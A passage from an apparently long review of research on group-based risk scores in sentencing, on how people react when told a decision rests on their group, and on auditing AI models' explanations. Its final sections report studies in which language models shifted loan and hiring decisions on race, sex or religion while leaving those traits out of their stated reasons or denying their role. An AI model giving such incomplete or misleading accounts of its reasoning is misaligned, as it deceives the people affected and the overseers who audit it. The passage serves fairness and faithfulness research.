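Judges might also take the caution to mean that some other method can identify a particular high-risk individual. Imrey and Dawid point out that if courts insisted on narrow margins of error for one person's risk, they would have to abandon every kind of risk assessment. The judge in Loomis's case took Loomis's history on supervision as a sign that he would fail again, which is also a generalization. A warning that applies only to the computer's generalizations could lead judges to put more trust in their own. That would often be a mistake. Imrey and Dawid cite half a century of research in which statistical predictions usually did at least as well as expert judgement. They accept that a judge should still consider a fact the score omits, such as a physical disability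 that makes violence impossible.

Legitimate objections to risk scores remain. Imrey and Dawid list small samples, formulas that may embed discrimination, tools that disagree about the same person (a form of the reference class problem), and results that don't carry over to another place or decade. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from forensic psychiatric hospitals and rated 49 of them at high risk of bias. Forty-one of the 50 reported only how well a tool ranks people. A tool can rank people well while overestimating everyone's risk, so these studies don't show whether the predicted outcome occurs in 35 of every 100 people given a 35 percent risk. The warning that nobody had checked COMPAS in Wisconsin is therefore more useful than the one about group data, because it identifies a problem the state could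 fix.

Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, treat the difficulty as common to all expert evidence, since scientists study groups while courts decide individual cases. They separate "framework" evidence, which describes a general finding, from "diagnostic" evidence, which applies it to the case. A framework expert might testify about whether mental illness is a risk factor for violence, while a diagnostic expert would help decide whether a particular offender will be violent again. Faigman and colleagues argue that courts should apply different tests to the two kinds of testimony, because an expert may be qualified to give one but not the other.

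A COMPAS report blurs this distinction by presenting a general finding as a bar chart in one defendant's file, where it looks like a diagnosis. In its caution, the Wisconsin court in effect told judges to read the chart as framework evidence, which describes a group. The report could make this easier by first stating how often people with the same answers reoffended, then listing the facts about the defendant that were not used in the score.

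### Whether the warning changes decisions

Even an accurate warning does little if judges ignore it. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a note on the ruling by the privacy group EPIC, quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction".

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the court's warning on 878 Americans with jury experience, who considered fifty real defendants. The warning changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely the defendants were to reoffend, but not their bail decisions. It also didn't make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

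These findings are compatible, because a participant who refuses bail when the estimated risk is 50 percent or higher will still refuse it if their estimate falls from 70 to 62. But some of the fifty cases should have been close to the threshold for many participants, so the lack of any effect on bail decisions suggests that the estimates did not change much.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried several ways to strengthen the warning. Writing it in plain language made essentially no difference, even when they also told participants how inaccurate the predictions were. Showing the prediction from the start, instead of letting participants first decide without it, did not help either. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how each case had turned out had a small effect, which became statistically significant only when they added strong graphical warnings. Participants then followed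 the advice less often, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

A warning that people notice can make their decisions worse. Suppose a program is right in 65 cases out of 100 and a person working alone is right in 55. When they disagree, the program is right more often, so a person who trusts it less in every case will lose accuracy. Ignoring the program helps only if the person does so mainly when it is wrong, and a warning that is identical on every score does not help identify those cases. A statement about the particular defendant, such as "the score does not reflect his recent stroke", could help.

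Researchers reached a similar result with 225 online workers, divided into three equal groups. Each worker predicted whether 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The first group saw only a short profile listing race, sex, age, charge and record. The second also saw the COMPAS score, and the third also saw the score with a disclaimer in the style of the Wisconsin warning. Workers earned $1, plus a $2 bonus if they were right more than 65 percent of the time.

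| What the workers saw | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, score and disclaimer | 53.5% |

Neither the score nor the disclaimer made a statistically significant difference, although COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. No worker mentioned the disclaimer when asked how they had used the scores.

But the disclaimer contained only the caution about minority offenders, so the experiment did not test the caution about group data. Accuracy was also an indirect measure of the disclaimer's effect. Workers who took the disclaimer seriously would presumably have discounted high scores for Black defendants, and a better test would have checked whether they did.

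In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers lowered each defendant's real score by 3 points for some workers and raised it by 3 for others, within the limits of the scale. The two groups then gave their own risk scores for the same defendants, averaging 3.88 and 5.96 respectively. This is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The follow-up did not test whether a disclaimer would have narrowed the gap.

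People seem to follow a score less closely if they make up their own minds first. In an earlier study without the court's warning, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, had participants make a prediction, see the computer's, then answer again. The advice had only a small effect, mostly moving participants towards predicting that the defendant would not reoffend. Having people commit to a prediction before they see a group-based score might therefore reduce anchoring more than a warning does, but it would also make them less likely to follow good advice.

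### What lay people can show about judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay people because judges differ in experience, local attitudes and familiarity with risk scores, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the advice. Researchers can randomly assign lay people to see the advice or not, so a difference between the groups probably comes from the advice. Such experiments are good evidence about whether a warning changes how lay people use a score.

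The experiments are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a courtroom. Participants read a few lines about each defendant, while a judge has a full report, hears from both lawyers and must defend the sentence on appeal. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also concede that their feedback and payments only imitate a judge's situation, since judges never learn immediately whether they were right and earn no bonus for it. The experiments also asked about reoffending or bail, whereas the Wisconsin warning applies to sentencing, which must also reflect how much punishment the offender deserves.

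These differences don't all favour judges. A judge who has read the same five cautions in hundreds of reports may stop noticing them, which an hour-long experiment can't detect. Legal training also doesn't prevent anchoring. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low number.

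Judges do depart from scores in practice. Researchers simulated what would have happened in one US state if judges had fully followed the sentencing recommendations that came with a risk score. The largest change was a rise in the relative incarceration rate of defendants under 23. Judges had apparently treated young people more leniently than recommended, perhaps because many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy even if it makes reoffending more likely. Judges can adjust for a trait in this way only if they know the score counted it against the defendant.

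A trial with judges would be more informative than further experiments with lay people. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) discusses a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that studied how judges made pretrial decisions using a different score, which includes age but not sex or race. It cautions that the design of such a trial can affect how judges respond to the scores. The law requires the five cautions at sentencing, so Wisconsin courts could not withhold them from a control group. But the courts could add two facts to a random half of the reports: how many people with the defendant's score reoffended, and what the score would have been for someone of the other sex.

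## How people react when told that a judgement about them rests on a group

Wisconsin warns judges that a risk score describes a group. The person being scored may react to this quite differently from a judge, partly because of what they had assumed the decision was based on.

### What people expect a decision to rest on

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells asked people to decide a lawsuit over a dog that a bus had killed. Some read that the Blue Bus Company ran 80 percent of the buses in the area. Others read that a witness who was right 80 percent of the time had identified the bus as a Blue one. Both groups thought it about equally likely that the bus was Blue. Yet in one experiment 67 percent of the people who read about the witness would have found against the company, compared with 8 percent of those who read about its share of the buses. Psychologists call this reluctance to decide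 a case on a base rate alone the Wells effect.

Courts make the same distinction, so lawyers and the public seem to share the intuition. The effect also suggests that explaining a base rate clearly won't make people accept a decision based on it. Rosa, the borrower, could agree that 12 in 100 recent movers fail to repay and still think it wrong to refuse her a loan for that reason.

However, Wells's participants judged a bus company and were not judged themselves. The gap may also be smaller than he found. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, note that later studies that reused his stories found smaller differences. In the 2022 paper's own version, 62 percent of participants expected a human judge to convict on the witness's word, and 44 percent on the company's share of the buses.

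English and colleagues mainly asked whether people expect computers to share this reluctance. In six experiments, 2,664 Americans predicted how a human judge and an autonomous computer would decide such cases. In the first four, participants expected both judges to give more weight to the witness, by about the same amount. The researchers had predicted a difference between the two, but no longer expected it when it appeared in the fifth experiment, which used a written story without pictures.

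In the sixth experiment, adding cartoons of the judges changed what participants expected of the computer. Participants who read only text expected the human judge to be more willing to punish a taxi company on a witness's word than on the company's share of the taxis, by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale. For the computer, the difference was only 0.05 points, but it was 0.47 points when cartoons accompanied the text. English and colleagues suspect that the cartoon made the computer seem more human.

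If that is right, people may expect a chat assistant to weigh their own circumstances as a person would, because it writes much as a person does. The man of 58 would then be more surprised to learn that his 3 percent is an average than if it had come from a calculator. This is speculation, because the experiments did not include assistants. They also measured what people expect, not how they react when told that a judgement rests on a group.

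In all six experiments, participants expected the computer to be more willing than the human to decide on whatever evidence it had. In the fifth, this difference was larger for punishments than for rewards. The researchers suggest that people think computers can't feel doubt. An assistant that says what it doesn't know might correct that impression.

### Stating a generalization aloud

A disclosure states a group-level generalization, and people may judge whoever states it. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 online workers that a man had performed surgery and that a woman had performed surgery. The man is statistically more likely to be a doctor, because about two thirds of American doctors are men and nurses also carry out some surgery. Only 7 percent of participants said this, while 93 percent said the two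 were equally likely to be doctors. Participants then read that a person called X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent, with an average rating of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

People also acted on that opinion. In another experiment, 402 participants could share 30 cents with X. They gave an average of 10 cents if X had called the man and woman equally likely, but 4 cents if X had favoured the man.

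Yet people made the same inference themselves when the researchers asked them for a probability. Participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one of them a doctor and the other a nurse. Those who learned that the man had performed surgery put the chance that he was the doctor at 86 percent on average, while those who learned that the woman had performed surgery put the chance that she was the doctor at 78 percent.

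In the last experiment, 348 people first estimated how likely someone who had spoken to air traffic control was to be the pilot, and later rated X's statement about surgery. Even those who gave X the lowest possible marks had rated a man about 10 percentage points more likely than a woman to be the pilot.

Cao and colleagues offer a kinder explanation for this apparent hypocrisy. Participants may have judged X by a base rate too, because they thought that most people who say such things are sexists, even though a statistician could also say them.

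The criticism also depended on the job. When the jobs were butcher, firefighter and construction worker, 604 other participants gave X neutral or slightly negative ratings. The proportion of men is similar among butchers and doctors, so the gender ratio can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people care more about equality in high-status jobs.

These experiments tested how people react to a third person's generalization about strangers, which is not quite a disclosure. X was also human, and people might judge a program more or less harshly. If the results do carry over, an assistant that tells an employer "With a man's name, I would have put her fourth" would attract the contempt that X did, while one that silently ranked Danielle seventh for the same reason would not. A developer who measured only how much users liked the answers would probably train the assistant to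 stop disclosing the reason without changing how it ranks people.

### Telling the person judged

The closest thing to a test of group-basis disclosure comes from Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*. They wrote invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, froze their bank account, or moved them off an overbooked flight. They then explained the decisions in four ways:

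- **Influence:** how strongly each factor counted for or against the person.
- **Sensitivity:** how much a factor would have had to differ to change the result.
- **Similar case:** what happened to one earlier customer who resembled the person.
- **Demographic:** how often the result occurred among people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

The demographic explanation names a group and gives a number, as a group-basis disclosure would. But it doesn't show whether being in the group changed the decision. A bank could truthfully report how many women's accounts it has frozen even if it ignored sex in its decisions.

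In the laboratory, 19 people in a British city thought aloud while they read the cases. Several objected to statistical inference itself. One said of an applicant, "he isn't the same person", and another complained that a decision was "reducing a human being to a percentage". A third saw no use in learning that 1.5 percent of women had their accounts frozen, because nothing could be done about it. But some accepted group reasoning when it matched their own beliefs. One participant understood why an insurer had refused a young man its lowest price, since young men have more accidents.

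The researchers then ran two experiments online. In the larger one, 325 people each read 12 cases, all with the same kind of explanation or all with none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair or deserved they found the decisions. In the smaller one, 65 people saw all four kinds of explanation for decisions about the same person, and the kind of explanation did affect their ratings. They rated explanations based on similar cases lowest, consistently below sensitivity explanations. Their ratings of demographic explanations were neither notably high nor notably low.

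Binns and colleagues think that people who repeatedly see the same kind of explanation stop noticing it. Neither experiment quite matches real life, where a refused applicant usually gets one notice and so has no chance to get used to such explanations or compare them. The participants also had nothing at stake, because the decisions were about invented people.

*Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni and Bonezzi, 2019) examines why patients resist care from AI. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the research included 11 surveys of more than 2,500 people, recruited on university campuses and online. The main reason for resistance was "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more resistant to AI care.

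The resistance disappeared when the care was for someone else. If concern about group-level reasoning works the same way, the people who read Binns and colleagues' invented cases probably reacted more mildly than real applicants would.

It also disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized. But a clinic could call the 3 percent "your personalized heart risk" just because it had used the man's age and sex. The word "personalized" might then remove the doubt that would lead him to ask about his blood pressure. A disclosure rule would have to cover such labels as well as omissions.

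These surveys compared AI care with human care. They did not compare patients who knew that a figure described a group with patients who didn't, so they show only that people already have the worry a disclosure might confirm. That worry can be outweighed, since a reanalysis of the data found that people clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better than the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal. Patients might therefore accept a group-based figure more readily if they also learned how accurate such figures are.

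Advertising research comes closer to the tenant's case because it tested how people react when a company admits to guessing about them. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) gave people different explanations of why they were seeing an advertisement. The Intercept (2018) reports that people whose explanation was "information that we inferred about you" were 17 percent less interested in buying than people who read that the advertiser had used information they had supplied, or who read no explanation. In a related experiment with 449 paid participants, interest fell by about 24 percent when the advertiser admitted to tracking them across websites.

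Disclosure can also help an advertiser. Boston University's *Can online ad transparency enhance ad effectiveness?* describes two field studies of loyalty programmes in which customers clicked on recommended items more often when they learned that the recommendations used information in a way they found acceptable. People seem to object to what a disclosure reveals rather than to disclosure itself. A company that wanted sales would therefore disclose its use of information that customers had supplied but not its guesses about them, even though customers most need to know about the guesses.

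However, the phrase "information that we inferred about you" doesn't tell customers that the inference rests on a group. It doesn't mention other people, and the company could have inferred a customer's taste from her own purchases. The outcome measured was also interest in a product, which is weak evidence of whether people felt wronged.

### What users make of an assistant's inferences

Some people will ask an assistant what it has assumed about them, but only if they suspect it has assumed something. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can anticipate these assumptions. They showed each of 240 American adults four short invented comments and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from them. Each comment gave away one trait, such as the writer's age, income or education.

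Participants spotted that trait 48 percent of the time, compared with the 40 percent expected from random answers. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent. For education, the trait the assistant guessed in the tenant's case, they did only slightly better than chance. Even these figures may overstate their ability, because someone who answered "likely" for every trait would have got a perfect score. Frequent chatbot users did no better than the other participants. These results count against a rule of disclosing only on request.

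When the researchers revealed which trait a model could infer, 44 percent of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, while 28 percent were not concerned about any. But the comments were made up and were not the participants' own. Participants also knew by then that the survey was about privacy, which may have raised their concern.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that read the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and listed what a language model could infer from them. For example, a model might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user felt under pressure at work while ill. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, half of which they had picked and half of which the tool had ranked as the most sensitive, for a total of 215 ratings.

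Most participants were more curious than upset. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings were 4.3 for interest, 4.0 for comfort with the inferences and 1.7 for distress. One said the tool was "almost like a journal". Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Much of the discomfort came from surprise. Inferences that seemed intrusive got an average comfort rating of 1.7 when they also seemed surprising and 3.2 when they did not. Telling users early what kinds of things an assistant infers might therefore make later disclosures less unpleasant, though the researchers did not test this.

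Participants also disliked inferences that misrepresented them. One user pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about that user. It inferred a lasting habit from another user's single request, and she wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." Some accurate inferences were unwelcome too, particularly when they concerned sensitive subjects or when users couldn't see why the system needed to know.

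Users' comfort also depended on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.8 when ChatGPT's provider would use the inference to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers would use it, and 2.3 when outside tools would act on it. This may explain why Kim and colleagues found that disclosing an inference put people off, while these ChatGPT users were mostly intrigued.

Participants in the study saw each inference and the messages behind it, but not the generalization that connected them, so the study did not fully test a group-basis disclosure. Asking for help with a sick note suggests pressure at work only because many people who ask for such help are under pressure. A full disclosure to the tenant would have three parts: "You misspelled several words. People who do that often had less schooling. So I left out the exceptions." The second sentence is the most likely to offend her, and nobody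 knows whether people would still react with curiosity if they were shown it.

The small sample limits what the results can show about other users. The participants lived in the United States, most used language models every day, and they rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may not have made the same ones.

### Marking a weak basis or leaving it out

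A developer might hope to keep users' trust by removing the weakest parts of an answer instead of explaining their weaknesses. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 employees of IBM, where both authors work. Participants read biographies written by ChatGPT in which 43 percent of the facts were wrong, then judged whether a related statement was true. They could check a Wikipedia page. Each participant saw one of five versions.

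| Version | Example | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | "before moving to Paris in 1950" | 3.2 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | The same words, in orange | 3.2 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | The same words, with the rest in blue | 3.3 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | "[..]" | 3.9 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | "another country in the 1950s" | 3.9 | 90% |

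Participants trusted the system significantly more when the doubtful parts were removed or made vague than in any other version. Participants who saw these versions also judged statements better than those who saw the doubtful parts highlighted, but not significantly better than those who saw the unchanged text.

This result is about removing errors, so it doesn't show that an assistant should stay silent about group-level generalizations. People had already checked the facts in the biographies, so the researchers knew which were false. Removing those made the biographies more accurate, and the extra trust was therefore deserved. A group average isn't false, so leaving it out removes accurate information. If the assistant cuts the words "the average for men of 58", the man still sees "about 3 percent" but no longer knows that it is a group average. If it tells him only that his risk is "fairly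 low", he loses the number as well.

The study also shows why trust is a poor measure of how well a disclosure works. A man who learns that his figure is an average should trust it less as a statement about his own heart. Do and Geyer could distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust because they also counted correct judgements, and highlighting did badly on that measure too. Disclosures that a conclusion rests on a group need a similar check, because marking part of an answer may not help people use it well.

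### How much the wording matters

Giving a number does not seem to be enough to prevent offence. Cao and colleagues repeated their surgery experiment with X saying that the man was "8 percentage points more likely" to be a doctor, in case "more likely" had suggested a huge gap. Participants still criticized X. But a difference in percentage points does not show how many doctors are women, whereas a statement such as "about one doctor in three is a woman" does. Researchers have not yet compared reactions to the two.

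Only indirect evidence supports wording such as "people like you". In the study by Binns and colleagues, the explanation that did worst described a similar case. It told a driver called Sarah about Claire, an earlier customer of about the same age and driving habits who had an accident the following year. One participant objected to such a comparison because the other person might have failed for reasons of his own, and another wanted to know how many customers a decision was based on. Both objections are weaker when the comparison is with a large group. A statement such as "Of 2,000 drivers like you, 90 had an accident" (the numbers are invented) might therefore do better than Claire's story, but it could also prompt the complaint about reducing people to percentages.

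In an earlier advertising experiment, a caption stating that an advertisement was "targeted specifically to you based on your online activity" made the advertisement more effective, while a caption citing "your demographic information" had no significant effect. People may prefer to be recognized for their actions rather than their demographic traits, which fits the laboratory participants' complaints about birthplace and sex. The benefit also seemed to depend on whether customers thought the targeting was accurate.

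The most promising wording tells people what would have changed the result, but perhaps only for some traits. Participants praised a refusal that told an applicant he would have got the loan if he had earned £2,000 more or asked for a smaller amount. Telling a woman that she would have been approved if she were a man follows the same form, but gives her nothing she can change. The disclosure may still be worth giving because it supports a complaint, but she is unlikely to find it as satisfying.

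There is even less evidence on how people react to generic claims given without figures, such as "Women leave this kind of job sooner." Researchers have mostly tested whether people or models accept such sentences. None of the experiments covered here compared the reactions of women given that sentence as the reason for a decision about them with the reactions of women given the figures.

### What no study has yet tested

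None of these studies compared the reactions of people who were truthfully told that their group had changed a real decision about them with the reactions of people who were told nothing. American Express did tell Kevin Johnson this in its letter, and he was furious, but one customer's reaction can't show whether another wording would have angered him less.

Researchers have also neglected people whom a generalization helps. Binns and colleagues chose only cases that ended badly. Yet when group membership decides who passes a test, most of those affected may be people who passed because of it. A man who learns that he got an interview partly because of his first name might feel embarrassed, defend the ranking or ignore the news. These studies also don't compare people who often face stereotypes with people who rarely do, although people who often face them could find a disclosure insulting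 in a familiar way when others would only find it curious.

The largest gap in the research is what people do after they are told. Most of the experiments asked for ratings of fairness, comfort or trust, but the best reason for disclosure is that people can then supply information the conclusion left out. A developer could test this by randomly giving users who ask about their heart risk one of three answers: the risk figure alone, the figure and the group it is based on, or both of these and a request for their blood pressure. The developer could count how many users supplied a reading, and later ask users whether they thought the assistant had assessed them personally.

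## Checking whether a disclosure is true

A language model's own account of its reasons is weak evidence that its disclosure is true. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues, such as a suggested answer, in test questions and found that models often followed the cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Researchers have since studied traits such as sex and religion instead of planted cues.

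### The paired-input test

In a paired-input test, testers change one trait in an input, keep the rest fixed and check whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a lender wants to know whether an applicant's religion affects its AI system's decisions. The lender takes 1,000 loan applications and writes two versions of each, identical except that one says the applicant belongs to a minority religion. The system then decides all 2,000.

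| | Approved without the trait | Refused without the trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved with the trait | 500 | 70 |
| Refused with the trait | 30 | 400 |

The system approves 570 applications with the trait and 530 without it, so the effect is 4 percentage points.

The 900 applications that got the same decision twice provide no evidence that religion matters, so McNemar's test, the standard method for paired decisions, uses only the 100 that flipped. If religion made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. On average, 50 would go each way, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 is four standard deviations above average. The lender can calculate McNemar's statistic, which is the square of that figure, as (70 − 30)²/100 = 16. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in one test out of 20, but a value of 16 or more in only about one out of 16,000.

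The lender then reads the reasons the system gave in the 100 flipped cases. If religion is among the reasons in only 12 of them, it is an unstated factor, because it shifts the system's conclusions but rarely appears in its explanations.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the lender had compared 1,000 applicants from the minority religion with 1,000 other people, the 4-point gap between approval rates of 57 and 53 percent would have had a margin of error of 4.4 points, so it could have been due to chance. With paired applications, the margin is only 1.9 points. The two versions of each application also have identical finances, unlike two groups of real applicants.

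### Searching for traits nobody thought to test

A tester who has to choose the traits in advance will probably choose sex and race and miss others. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses the traits automatically. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and shows three from each group to a language model, which proposes traits that might sway a decision. This model sees the applications but not the decisions, so it can't pick traits to fit the results. For each trait, a second model writes two versions of every application, one with more of the trait and one with less. A third model discards traits whose edits also changed something else, which removed 42 percent of the proposed traits.

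The program then drops any trait that the tested model cites in more than 30 percent of either its ordinary answers or its answers when a decision flips. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count as citing it.

Testing 100 traits at the usual threshold of one in 20 would produce about five false discoveries by chance alone. The researchers therefore divide the threshold by the number of traits (the Bonferroni correction). For 100 traits, this raises the value McNemar's statistic must exceed from 3.84 to about 12.1, and the lender's 16 is still above it. The program also works in stages, starting with 200 applications, and stops testing a trait early once it has clearly passed or has little chance of passing. This saves about a third of the cost.

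Of the 152 candidate traits in the test of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, only three remained after screening. The screening excluded 68 traits that the model cited too often in its ordinary answers, 59 that it cited too often when its decision flipped, and 22 that had no significant effect.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on synthetic loan and university applications and on real résumés.

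| Task | Trait that raised the chance of success without being cited | Models affected, out of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Female | 5 |
| Hiring | Black, or a name suggesting it | 5 |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | 1 |
| Loans | Female | 5 |
| Loans | Fluent English | 3 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | 2 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | 4 |
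| Admissions | Female | 3 |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, and all favoured women or racial minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, though they have no direct evidence for this. With these models, Danielle would be more likely to gain than lose from her name, and Daniel might have reason to complain. An employer that guessed the direction of the bias from the history of discrimination would write a false disclosure.

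Religion was an unstated factor only for Claude Sonnet 4. The program dropped it for the other six models because they cited it too often. Over 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of its answers in pairs where its decision flipped. In one pair, it called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in the version it refused and outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the version it approved.

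Ethnicity had a larger effect on the same model, 6 points, but the model's explanations mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7 percent of flipped cases. One applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the explanation called this "exceptionally high for a janitor" and flagged possible fraud. When it described him as African American, the explanation called this a "strong income level" and the model approved the loan. Both explanations refer to a real feature of the application, so someone who read only one of them could not tell that anything was missing.

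The result for fluent English resembles the tenant's case. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, approved loan applications in flawless English 3.5 percentage points more often than the same applications with grammatical errors, but mentioned language in only 1 percent of the cases where the decision changed. In a hiring test, fluent English raised acceptance by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79 percent of its answers. A model can therefore cite a trait in one task and rarely mention it in another, so a lender can't rely on someone else's hiring test.

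Arcuschin and colleagues tested their program by instructing a model to favour certain traits and either hide or disclose the preference. The program flagged 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and, correctly, none of the 40 disclosed ones. In the six cases it missed, the model that checks for citations wrongly recorded that the tested model had cited the trait.

About a third of the reported effects have confidence intervals that include zero. This is a weak reason to doubt them, because the researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate samples, which ignores the pairing. The same formula would fail to confirm the lender's 4-point effect, even though McNemar's test easily detects it.

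### Other tests, including newer models

The résumés came from an earlier paper by Karvonen and Marks, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), for which they had chosen race and sex by hand. When they gave models a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated paired candidates almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, which also favoured Black and female candidates.

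In one of these settings, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed. Its reasoning didn't mention either trait as a factor for any of those decisions.

The gaps varied with the prompt in ways that would be hard to predict. With Meta's company description, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning first, then returned when the researchers added the 10 percent limit. An employer should test a model with the exact prompt it uses for hiring, because a model that passes with a simpler prompt may still fail with the real one.

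Huijzer and Chen worked with the Dutch employment and benefits agency on *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to answer yes or no to requests for things like mortgages and work visas, in English and Dutch. They recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of counting answers, which reveals shifts too small to change a decision. Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans.

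The size of the effect depended on how the request conveyed the trait. In the study's estimates for GPT-4o in English, stating that an applicant was female instead of male would raise the chance of a "yes" from about 88.3 to 89.4 percent on a typical request. When only a first name indicated sex, the chance rose by about 0.1 percentage points. A tester who changed only first names might have concluded that sex had no effect. The models gave no reasons, so we can't tell from the study whether they would have cited these traits.

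Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, examined 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are more recent though no longer the latest. They used a different test, based on the idea that a true explanation should help people predict what the model will do next. For example, a model would judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

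(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained information about how the models decide.

But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The figure was 6 to 8 percent for the three newer models named above. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

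Despite such examples, the overall results don't support the view that models hide their use of sensitive traits. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in sex, race or age didn't make misleading explanations more likely, but changes in education did. Mayne and colleagues think models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts. They didn't count how often the newer models cite a trait that has reversed a hiring or loan decision, so it's unclear whether the omissions found in older models have become rarer.

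Reading the reasoning more carefully probably won't reveal the omissions. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions with conflicting knowledge. Most models' step-by-step reasoning stayed very similar when they reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and only the final attribution changed.

### What a paired-input test can miss

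The program counts any statement about a trait's role as citing the trait, even a denial. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote that a demographic detail was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the detail did affect the decision, the denial is worse than silence because it falsely reassures the reader. A test of disclosures should record acknowledgments, denials, and omissions of a trait's role separately.

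The 30 percent limit is also too low for judging disclosures. If a model cites religion in 31 of 100 flipped cases, the program no longer lists religion as an unstated factor, even though the model left it out of the other 69 explanations. The limit is useful for finding hidden factors, but a model that passes it can still mislead most of the people affected.

Names raise a different difficulty because they can signal several traits at once. Replacing Emily with Lakisha changes the apparent race, but may also suggest a different class or age. Language skills can be just as ambiguous. QwQ-32B, one of the seven models, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it. To find out why, the researchers tested four models on résumés that mentioned fluent Spanish, French, German or Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German raised it by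 2 points at most. Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. Spanish therefore seems to have signalled ethnicity as well as a skill, although each comparison used only 200 pairs. A disclosure that an applicant succeeded "because you speak Spanish" would be true but would omit the apparent role of ethnicity.

Proxies can also remain after the edit. If a tester changes Danielle to Daniel but leaves a women's college on the application, the test may underestimate the effect of sex. Karvonen and Marks demonstrated the problem by removing identifying details from résumés and adding membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A model could cite the college as its reason, and a program that searches for mentions of race would not flag the explanation.

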